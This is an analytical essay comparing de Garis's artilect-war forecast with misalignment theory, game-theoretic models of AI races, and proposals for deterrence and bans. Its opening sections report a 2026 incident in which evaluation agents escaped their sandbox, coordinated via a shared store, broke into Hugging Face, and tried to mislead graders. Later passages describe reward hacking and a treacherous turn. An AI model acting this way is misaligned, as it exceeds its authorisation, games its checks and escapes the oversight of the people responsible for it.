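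In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards and put each agent, a copy of a model that can act on a computer by itself, in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these rarely gave up. They found they could leave notes for each other in a shared software store, and then that they could reach the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, without anyone having planned it, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own commands on 41 of its servers' worker processes.

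Two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

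This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. OpenAI had not asked the agents to collect passwords or break into another company, but they sought passwords and access because both were useful for passing the test. Some noted in their written reasoning that they had no authorisation, but continued.

In other ways the agents behaved differently from Omohundro's chess robot, which would not throw away its game to help a stranger win. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others. "Recruiters" on the message board looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. The agents picked up goals from each other, somewhat as people do in a crowd. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that they tried to mislead the automatic graders but that it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human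 reviewers. The incident is good evidence that capable systems will use harmful means to pursue goals nobody chose for them, but much weaker evidence that they will hide their intentions and work towards control of the world.

Some engineers doubt that the models' motives are the main issue. SC Media's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* quotes Eric Brandwine of Amazon, who blames the infrastructure and controls around the models more than models "going rogue". OpenAI calls the episode an outlier that required several rare conditions at once. It later built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold.

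OpenAI has an obvious interest in that finding. Even if it is right, 1% of 700 agents is still seven, and a single agent founded the message board. Brandwine also shares the misalignment account's main premise. He told SC Media that a goal-seeking system will pursue whatever path accomplishes its objective, and he concludes that engineers should build stronger barriers. Researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The independent investigators had only six days at OpenAI, concentrated on a single week of activity and had to let the company remove confidential information, so the evidence about how the behaviour arose in training comes mostly from OpenAI.

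### The machine or the neighbour

De Garis forecasts that people will kill each other in a conflict over building artilects, while the misalignment account expects the machine to kill people, though it may not see them as enemies. De Garis also writes in the draft that humanity's survival might be "a matter of supreme indifference" to the artilects, and that they could exterminate people for no reason at all. He and Yudkowsky would agree that indifference is enough for a machine to kill people. They disagree about whether people will be killing each other before a machine is able to kill them.

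In de Garis's forecast, war starts because people fear a machine that nobody has finished building. On the misalignment account, the trigger is a technical event, the moment when a system with the wrong goals becomes able to defeat human opposition, and this can happen while the public is content. People could therefore fight de Garis's war over a harmless machine, or welcome one that could end humanity. Opinion polls would help to predict the war, but they would not show whether a popular machine was safe.

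De Garis also expects accidents, which he calls "partial disasters", to give plenty of warning. Bostrom's treacherous turn implies instead that a dangerous machine may look better and better until it is too late.

On this point the events of 2026 mostly favour de Garis. On 12 May, two months before the attack, an agent left the first note asking other agents for help. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and OpenAI's staff traced it to agents using the software store as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded the store and put it out of action. The evaluations resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. The agents were not hiding from their makers, and the warnings still did not prevent the attack. De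 Garis's scenario also requires partial disasters that frighten the public, while most of these warnings reached only a few engineers.

De Garis and the misalignment writers also recommend different responses. De Garis thinks a friendly artilect is impossible to guarantee, so he offers no technical remedy and asks for a public debate and a decision. Misalignment writers have mostly asked for research into giving machines the right goals. Several turned to politics as they lost confidence that the research would be ready in time. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes legal caps on the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, along with strict liability for the most dangerous systems. He would still allow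 powerful "Tool AI" and wants to prevent only systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

Yudkowsky has moved much closer to de Garis on this point. By 2025 he was arguing that nobody knew how to make a superintelligence friendly with present methods and that politicians should outlaw it, which is close to what de Garis had told Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Yudkowsky still believes the problem has a solution, which humanity might find with much more time. But a worldwide halt raises the conflict de Garis had been describing since 1989, because someone has to persuade or compel the people who want to continue. Misalignment theory treats humanity as one party facing the machine and doesn't address what happens when half of humanity disagrees with the other half.

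### Systems that people can test but not understand

Both accounts depend on the same gap in knowledge. The Terrans refuse to bargain because nobody can predict what an evolved artilect will do, an argument de Garis calls "unpredictable complexity". He admits that a patient engineer could trace a single evolved module step by step and explain what it had done, but this would not help anyone predict or design the next one. Even the artilect would probably not understand its own behaviour.

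The argument carries over to present-day AI with little change. The developers of a language model calculate which way to adjust each number instead of mutating the model blindly. But they also judge the result by its score, and they end up with a network that nobody designed in detail. Aguirre writes that people are not much better at understanding such a system than at discerning thoughts by looking inside a brain. Researchers have since learned to identify some of the concepts a network uses, but they are far from certifying what a large model will do.

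De Garis counted it as an advantage that the engineer could ignore everything except the score, but he missed the danger that the score itself could reward the wrong behavior. In 1994 the computer artist and researcher Karl Sims was evolving simulated creatures to move across the ground, much as de Garis had done with his stick legs. Some of them grew tall and fell over, because falling counted as moving. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, when a system earns a high score in a way its makers did not intend. A more recent case appears in the report by OpenAI. During training, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a high score, so the training made it more likely to do such things again.

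The Terrans' motive for war also rests on this ignorance. If engineers could show even people who distrusted them how a machine would behave, the Terrans would lose their argument from self-defence. De Garis's war is in that sense one possible consequence of failing to solve the alignment problem, and it could happen even if the machine were aligned, as long as nobody could tell that it was.

### Four combinations

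How the two accounts relate depends on two unknowns. The first is how long machines will take to reach superintelligence, which de Garis thinks must be more than about five years for opposing camps to form. The second is whether developers can ensure that the machines behave safely and convince their opponents of it.

| | Nobody can assure safe behaviour | Developers can assure safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
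| Short climb | Extinction without a war | A struggle to be first |
| Long climb | A ban, or de Garis's war | A dispute over values alone |

If the climb is short and nobody can be sure the machine is safe, the outcome depends on what the machine happens to do. De Garis allows for this case, and writes that artilects might then escape human control "in seconds". Extinction is possible but not automatic, because the machine may still turn out to be harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares think the chance of that is negligible. Someone who believes that training mostly works would put it much higher. Neither side can settle the question by experiment, because testing a real superintelligence would itself run the risk.

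If AI became superintelligent quickly and was "safe" in the sense of reliably doing what its developers wanted, people would fear its owner rather than the machine itself. The developers might work for a hostile government, and if one country could pull far ahead of the rest within months, its rivals would have reason to panic even if the machine worked as planned. Aguirre warns that major powers will not sit idly by while an adversary develops such an advantage. The result could be war, perhaps nuclear war, but both sides would want the machine, so hardly anyone would be fighting for the Terran cause.

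De Garis's forecast fits a future in which people watch the machines improve for decades and nobody can reassure them. That could lead to a war or to a ban that holds, depending largely on how easy it is to build an artilect in secret. De Garis imagines people building them in basements and in hidden rooms in asteroids. So far the most capable systems have required enormous data centres full of specialised chips. As Aguirre points out, only a handful of companies make those chips, so governments could track them. If that remains true, the Terrans could stop the Cosmists by watching factories and power stations, without exterminating anybody. If later machines need far less equipment, de Garis's worry would apply again, because cheating would be easier and the people most afraid of extinction would have to choose between trusting the Cosmists and attacking them.

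Slow progress toward superintelligence would also give researchers more time to find a way to ensure that it behaves safely. De Garis leaves this out because he thinks the search is hopeless. If he is wrong, engineers might remove the reason for fighting during the decades in which his two camps are arming themselves.

If researchers eventually solve alignment, people would no longer fear that the machines might turn on them, but they would still disagree about whether to build them. A Terran could accept that an artilect would treat people well forever and still refuse to live as the second most important species on the planet. Aguirre makes a similar argument, that even if a superintelligence treated people well, the future would belong to it and not to them. A Cosmist could still think it a tragedy to stop at the human level. A proof about how machines behave would not settle this disagreement.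 A dispute over values alone could still turn violent, as disputes over religion and slavery have. But de Garis expects billions of deaths because he thinks both sides will believe the survival of the species is at stake, and if alignment were solved, the Terrans would no longer have that reason to risk everything.

The Terrans might still have good grounds for fear if alignment were solved. An obedient machine does what its owner wants, and the owner may be a Cosmist who wants humanity to make way for something greater. Solving alignment would give such a person a reliable way to end the species. The Terrans would then fear other human beings, as de Garis always said they would.

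### Where each account is weakest

The misalignment account is hard to test. Its supporters can count it as confirmation when agents break into a company, and when a model behaves well they can say that it is too weak to show its true goals or that it has noticed the test. The treacherous turn is logically sound, but a theory that predicts both good and bad behaviour gains little support from either. The agents that researchers have observed are also less single-minded than the machines the theory describes. They follow conflicting instructions, take up each other's projects and write their plans in plain words.

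Supporters can reasonably reply that their claim is about systems that do not exist yet, and they can point to intermediate predictions, such as that more capable models will find more elaborate ways to cheat. In the training runs behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common as training went on. This supports the general argument, but not a probability of extinction close to one.

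The strongest objection to de Garis is that humanity could die out without his war. If superintelligent machines are dangerous and arrive quickly, they would kill both Terrans and Cosmists before the two sides could fight. If the machines arrive slowly, war is still only one of several possible responses, and winning it would not make the next artilect any safer. De Garis's forecast suggests trying to reconcile the two camps. That would be worth doing, but it would not protect humanity if they agreed to build a misaligned machine.

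De Garis could answer that the misalignment writers have the order of events wrong. People react to a danger before it arrives, sometimes violently, and a theory that begins when superintelligence arrives leaves out the decades before. This objection is fair, and it is strongest if superintelligence takes a long time to develop.

### Accounts in between

Several writers have described catastrophes that fit neither picture. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe one that involves no rebellion or war. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. That need weakens as AI takes over these roles. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. Each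 handover to AI looks sensible to whoever makes it, and a firm or country that refuses falls behind. Eventually, people may have no way to regain control of institutions that no longer depend on them.

Humanity could be disempowered even if every machine obeyed its owner, so guaranteeing the machines' behaviour would not prevent it. Disempowerment is also compatible with a slow rise in machine intelligence. So even in the case where humanity supposedly has only its values left to argue about, it could lose power before the argument ended. The weak point is the assumption that voters and governments will keep accepting changes that leave them worse off. De Garis would expect them to revolt, and he may be right, but by then they might have little power to do so.

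In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intends it: states, institutions such as companies, individuals, or the AI itself. They illustrate each possibility with a story and attach no probabilities. In the story where nobody intends the deaths, robots acquire legal rights and soon outnumber human voters and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it, and most people starve.

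Their story about companies comes closest to de Garis's plot. Robotics firms grow powerful enough to defend themselves, and governments feel threatened. Employees who trust their governments resign, so the remaining workforce grows more hostile to the state. De Garis predicted that the staff of weapons laboratories would divide in the same way. After fighting breaks out, one desperate firm releases a deadly pathogen and offers its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, much as de Garis's asteroid colonists threaten the Earth with a plague. The bargaining fails and most people die. But the two sides are fighting over who controls the robots, and the question of whether humanity should build its own successors never comes up.

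That wish does appear in the story about individuals, where a few of the people plotting to kill everyone hold the most extreme Cosmist opinion and want to give AI a fresh start without humans. If a handful of people with powerful AI could carry out such a plan, the size of the Cosmist camp, which de Garis measured by shows of hands, would hardly matter.

Critch and Tsimerman do include a world war between people who accept machine rule and people who reject it, in the story where it is the AI that intends to kill. Two AI systems announce that they have taken over the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few per cent of humanity, but less than half, decide to obey. They include employees of the firm that built some of the robots, who know what the machines can do. Most of those who obey are not Cosmists in de Garis's sense, because they are joining the side that seems likely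 to win and have no vision of a higher species.

De Garis's Terrans strike before the artilects exist, but in this story the war begins after the machines have taken power, and those who reject them lose, as his Terrans had feared. The survivors live comfortably under AI rule for a time, while the machines build an economy that can run without people. The machines then use all living things as raw material, including the people who fought on their side.

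## Models of AI races and preventive attack

De Garis describes a war that leaves almost everybody worse off, but he never explains why the two camps fail to make a deal beforehand. Political scientists have asked that question about ordinary wars for decades. More recently, researchers have modelled races to develop AI and asked whether states would attack each other to prevent a superintelligence from being built.

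### Why enemies usually have a deal to make

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the puzzle from which many political scientists still start. Both sides know beforehand that fighting is expensive, so they should prefer to settle. He imagines two people dividing $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight and has a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. On average, a fight is worth

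0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30

to each of them. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting, and there are plenty of these, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The fight would waste $40, and that waste leaves room for a deal.

Clear-headed enemies can still fail to reach a deal if they hide what they know. If both people feel sure of winning, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. They could compare their information, but each has a reason to bluff. In 1904, Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of beating Russia if it attacked at once. Russia's leaders expected to win and refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and a full explanation would have revealed the war plan.

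Enemies may also be unable to trust each other's promises, even if they agree about who would win. A country that is growing stronger would like to assure its neighbour that it won't demand more later, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to. The neighbour may then launch a *preventive attack*, one made now because the attacker expects its opponent to become too strong later. In Fearon's analysis, the neighbour fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, and this can lead it to attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

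Finally, the prize may be impossible to share, such as a throne. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, since the winner can usually compensate the loser with something else. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that the real obstacle is again a promise that nobody can enforce. He compares war over an indivisible prize to a lottery in which both sides also suffer the damage of fighting. If one side has a 70% chance of winning, both would do better to hold a random draw with the same odds. But the loser of the draw might fight anyway, because nobody can enforce a promise to accept the result.

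### What Cosmists and Terrans could agree on

De Garis thinks the dispute over artilects has only two answers, yes and no. But people could limit machine intelligence at any level and review the limit in ten years or in two hundred. Even a Terran who finds any risk of extinction intolerable would have trouble justifying a choice of war instead of Powell's lottery. If the Cosmists have a 30% chance of winning a war, both the war and the lottery carry a 30% chance of artilects, but the war also kills people.

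Secrecy is a more serious problem. The Cosmists have a strong reason to hide how close they are to building an artilect, because revealing it might provoke an attack. The Terrans can't tell whether they have years or weeks, so they may attack a laboratory that is nowhere near success. The Terrans would also hide their own preparations, so the Cosmists could easily underestimate how close they were to war.

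The worst problem is that neither side can make a promise the other can rely on. In an ordinary preventive war, the country that makes a promise is the one that has to keep it. The Cosmists might sincerely promise that their artilect will leave the Earth alone, but they would be promising on behalf of a mind that doesn't exist yet and that they may not control. If the Cosmists gave up their weapons and laboratories, nothing would stop the Terrans from carrying out the purge anyway. A loose movement also can't sign a treaty for all its members, as a government can for a state.

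Powell's model gives a rough idea of how much power must shift before an attack makes sense. Let d be the share of the prize that war destroys, and let Δ be the amount by which waiting lowers a side's chance of winning. A patient side gains from attacking now if

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

De Garis gives the Terrans about an even chance against the Cosmists and no chance against artilects, so Δ is 0.5. The condition then holds only if the war destroys less than a third of what the Terrans are fighting for. If that is humanity itself, a war that kills a quarter of all people meets the condition, but one that kills half does not.

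Powell's model assumes that war would hurt even the stronger side, which therefore leaves the weaker side a share to avoid fighting. That assumption may not hold for an artilect, which would have no such reason to share if it could win without losses. If the Terrans expected to be left with nothing, attacking early would look better to them than waiting, however much the war destroyed. The first-strike window that de Garis describes therefore makes sense for Terrans who believe that the machine will be overwhelmingly strong and will share nothing.

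### How many lives a war would have to save

Even if no deal is possible, the Terrans still have to ask whether a war would save more people than it kills. Let p be the chance that artilects would kill everyone, and q the chance that a war would stop the artilects. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the war saves on average

q × p × 8 billion

lives, and the Terrans gain from it only if this is more than the number of war dead. If the war kills 2 billion people, q × p must exceed 25%. With even odds of stopping the artilects, p would have to be above 50%. (This is slightly unfair to the war, because if it fails, the artilects might have killed some of its victims anyway. Allowing for that, p has to exceed 40%.) If the war kills 5 million people, q × p need only exceed about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600.

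De Garis says that the chance of extermination may be remote. If "remote" means 1%, even a war that was certain to prevent extermination would save only 80 million lives on average. A war that killed 2 billion people would therefore kill far more than it saved, and he has larger death tolls in mind. Counting only people now alive, his Terrans can justify gigadeath only if they think extermination is quite likely.

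Many people believe that extinction would be worse than 8 billion deaths, because nobody would be born afterwards. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with 100 million births a year, there would be a trillion future people. If their lives count as much as those of the living, the thresholds fall by a factor of about 126.

| War dead | Lowest q × p, living people only | Lowest q × p, with a trillion future people |
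|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.06% | 0.0005% |
| 80 million | 1% | 0.008% |
| 2 billion | 25% | 0.2% |

On this count, a small suspicion is enough to justify killing 2 billion people. Some philosophers would reject the calculation because they think a person who is never born loses nothing. A Terran who accepts it must also redefine q. A war that delays artilects by 80 years protects people alive today nearly as well as one that stops them permanently, but only a permanent stop protects the trillion future people. De Garis does not expect any war to achieve that, so q is close to zero on his own forecast.

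The war itself might also end humanity, especially with the plagues and plant-eating machines in de Garis's scenario. If there is a 1% chance of that, q × p has to exceed 1% even without counting the war's other deaths. A Cosmist can also use the same method to conclude that the Terrans are about to commit the greatest crime in history, if he adds a trillion future artilects and values each more than a person.

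A war also has to be better than the other ways of stopping artilects. Suppose p is 50%, a war would succeed 70% of the time and a ban with inspections 60%. The war passes the test for 2 billion dead, because 0.7 × 0.5 is 35%. But compared with the ban, it saves only

(0.7 − 0.6) × 0.5 × 8 billion = 400 million

more lives, at a cost of 2 billion. On these figures, the ban would have to work less than 20% of the time before war became the better choice.

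A verifiable ban would also ease the problem of broken promises, since the Terrans would not have to trust the Cosmists if they could detect a violation in time to act. Aguirre wants developers to report the computing power they use in a standard form, and chipmakers to build the limits into the chips, much like the security features in phones. These measures would work only as long as dangerous systems need many such chips.

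### A race without Cosmists

The Terrans' estimate of p depends partly on how careful the builders are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition among several teams to build the first powerful AI affects their caution.

Each of n teams has a skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with skill 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with skill 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4 and whose AI then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

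Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others each get 1 − e, where e is their *enmity*. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's skill, not even its own, and that all teams choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x ÷ μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and in those cases it has raised the chance of disaster by x. The gain and the loss balance when

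s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so that s = μ ÷ (e × n).

(If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.) Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 1, so that dropping all precautions is worth as much as the greatest possible skill, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team's skill is known | Each team knows its own skill | All teams know every skill |
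|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. However, if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner will probably be a highly skilled team that doesn't need to cut safety. Surprisingly, more information increases the risk, because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by cutting safety. When all the teams know each other's skills, the leader can keep its safety level only as high as its lead divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

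These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that no government sets minimum standards, and that a team can't gain customers by being careful. The more useful result is that teams can become reckless without being Cosmists. Every team regards a disaster as the worst possible outcome, but with two teams at full enmity the chance of one is at least 50%. Fear of a rival could be enough to make people accept a risk that de Garis thought would require something like a religion.

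Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge. Openness may have mixed effects, though. In Fearon's theory, secrets can cause wars, but in the Armstrong model, knowing about the other side's progress can make everyone less careful. An inspection that reassured the Terrans might also lead a developer to take less care by showing that its rival was only a month behind.

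### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In the race model, a losing team can only work faster or accept defeat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a losing state could also disable the winner's project. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote it.

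Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing towards superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or fails, because it could either lose control of the machine and endanger everyone, or keep control and have everyone else at its mercy. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and any state that starts one must expect them to. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers. Each government would support building its own superintelligence, as de Garis's Cosmists do, while opposing its rivals' projects, as his Terrans do.

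Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to stay stable on its own. They want governments to make clear in advance which projects would provoke a response, and how strong it would be. They also want data centres far from cities, and inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday AI services. They advise states not to fortify their data centres, just as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. They intend the standoff to be temporary and to give states a motive to find ways to check on each other.

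The three consider the alternatives worse. They expect a voluntary halt to fail because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify it. They think a crash programme to build superintelligence first would be easy to detect and would invite the attack it was meant to prevent. They also fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control if the alternative were defeat. For comparison, they cite physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project, who worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, put the acceptable risk at three in a million.

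Sabotaging a machine might kill nobody, so judged by the number of deaths, it is far easier to justify than de Garis's purge. This also makes sabotage more tempting, and it could still lead to a war that nobody planned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects become well protected against sabotage, only the threat of open military attack will remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

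MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A government can wait for a nuclear attack and still retaliate, since some of its weapons will survive. Under MAIM, a government that waits too long may permanently lose its chance to respond, so in a crisis it has to act early and on uncertain evidence. A missile launch is also hard to mistake for anything else, while training a dangerous AI may look much like training a harmless one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work. The same month, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence.

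Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They argue that a state could not easily escape the threat by putting its data centres underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, giving rivals years to respond. To deal with uncertain evidence, they suggest AI inspectors that could report whether a project was following the rules without revealing its secrets. In August 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Much of their case rests on comparing MAIM with the alternatives, and a dangerous policy can indeed be better than an open race. But the comparison depends on their low opinion of treaties, and inspections good enough to keep MAIM stable would also do much to make a treaty enforceable.

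Research on earlier arms programmes supports both sides. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses a model by the Yale political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro of power shifts that states bring about themselves, for example by developing nuclear weapons. If the other side can see the programme and would attack it, the state has no reason to start one, so there is no war. War comes when the other side can't see clearly whether a programme exists and has to guess. The United States guessed wrong in 2003, when it invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. MAIM could therefore prevent war when an AI project is plainly visible, but it could cause war when a state wrongly believes a rival has one.

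### A ban backed by force

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for using force to stop AI in March 2023, in an article for *Time* magazine. An open letter had just asked developers to pause for six months, and he thought this was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would track the chips and be willing to destroy by airstrike any large computing cluster built by a country outside the agreement. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

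A rough calculation shows why this looks reasonable to Yudkowsky and monstrous to many others. Suppose the policy carries a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion people, which is an average of 100 million deaths. If p is close to 100%, as Yudkowsky believes, the policy saves lives on average as long as it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. If p is 1%, even complete success would save only 80 million lives on average, so the policy is a mistake. People who value human life equally can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the air strike because they estimate p differently.

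Yudkowsky shares the Terrans' motive but not their methods. He wants governments to destroy equipment, acting under a public rule that also binds their own laboratories. De Garis's Terrans plan to exterminate the people who might build artilects. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, Cosmists could still argue for artilects as long as they didn't build one.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). One article lets members take "Protective Actions," including limited military action as a last resort, against a state that is trying to build a superintelligence. The drafters write that similar agreements often leave such threats unspoken, but they prefer to state theirs openly so that everyone understands the incentives and the treaty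 can limit abuse. Any force must aim only at preventing superintelligence and stop once the threat is gone, and the treaty requires a review of each action.

This answers the complaint by Hendrycks and colleagues that treaties without force are ineffective, and it brings the two proposals fairly close together. The main difference is that under MAIM each state judges for itself whether a rival's project is too dangerous, while the treaty would define a violation beforehand and have others check the judgement. That should reduce mistaken attacks. But neither proposal deals well with a violator that has nuclear weapons. The treaty's members could probably enforce the ban on a small country. Against the United States or China, they would be threatening a war that might kill more people than they hoped to save, and the violator might well assume they were bluffing.

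### Whether a state would really attack

Most research on preventive war over AI is about states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. The likelihood depends largely on whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear-armed country. If it could not, nuclear-armed losers of the race could still destroy the winner and would have less reason to panic.

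In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, will not end the nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. He worries more that it could put weapons of mass destruction into many more hands. Fearon, who did most to clarify the logic of preventive war, thus doubts that AI will produce the kind of power shift that causes one. A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, concludes that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and that if it doesn't, the race threatens international security whoever wins.

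Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect superintelligence to remove that vulnerability, so they argue that a race to build it would give rivals a strong reason to attack. They cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly end up in direct military conflict. This is suggestive, but players in a game don't have to live with the results. Katzke and Futerman think an American project could escape attack only if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence means, the United States had deceived them about its progress, or China was confident enough of winning to wait. A government can't rely on any of these for long. Gathering the whole project in one well-guarded place would also make it harder to steal from but easier to destroy in a single attack.

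How well rivals understand the danger may matter most. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* starts its list of premises with the claim that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China's leaders don't believe this, the argument for an attack fails. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it likely that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but also lead them to neglect the danger of a machine escaping control. De Garis spent decades trying to make people take artilects seriously, and this reasoning implies that his success would have made war more likely, as he half suspected.

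Rendall and colleagues give other reasons for doubt. An attack might not end the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI begin to improve itself very rapidly. They also point to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. An AI race could turn a crisis there into a war. People would then be fighting over territory and national power, with AI as one more reason, much as Goertzel expected when he doubted de Garis's forecast.

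Uncertainty adds to the danger. AI can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues observe, and two states could each conclude that they were ahead, as in 1904. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, mostly because neither side could trust the other's promises. In the Perry World House volume, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that faster development could therefore make the world more stable. De Garis would agree that a shorter period leaves less time for war. But Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners, risking catastrophic accidents.

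A leading state could instead try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how it might convince them that it would not use a decisive advantage to dominate them. It would not have to persuade them completely, because even a modest gain in confidence could keep them from going to war. Reassurance fails if the leader does intend to dominate, and it can't remove the problem Fearon identified, since the state would be making its promise before it had the power to break it.

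Rendall and colleagues also consider a preventive war between humans and an AI. An AI that was not yet superintelligent might expect humans to switch it off, while humans might fear that it would soon be too strong to stop. Each side would have an incentive to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate.

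## States and companies in the race since 2017

The race models assume that somebody wants to win badly enough to cut corners. De Garis expected the pressure to keep building to come from the military rivalry between the United States and China and from an artificial-brain industry that would become the largest in the world. He thought the military rivalry would be the stronger pressure.

### The two engines

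Canada published the first national AI strategy in March 2017. China followed in July with a far more important one, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan (then about $150 billion). That September, Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In 2019 the United States issued an executive order on maintaining its leadership in AI, and the White House titled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*.

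These plans are mostly about economic growth, public services and armies, and none of them proposes to build a successor to humanity. But de Garis named the right two rivals when few people thought of China as a power in AI. He expected rival national brain-building institutions, comparable to NASA and the European Space Agency, to do the work, whereas private companies now build nearly all the most capable systems.

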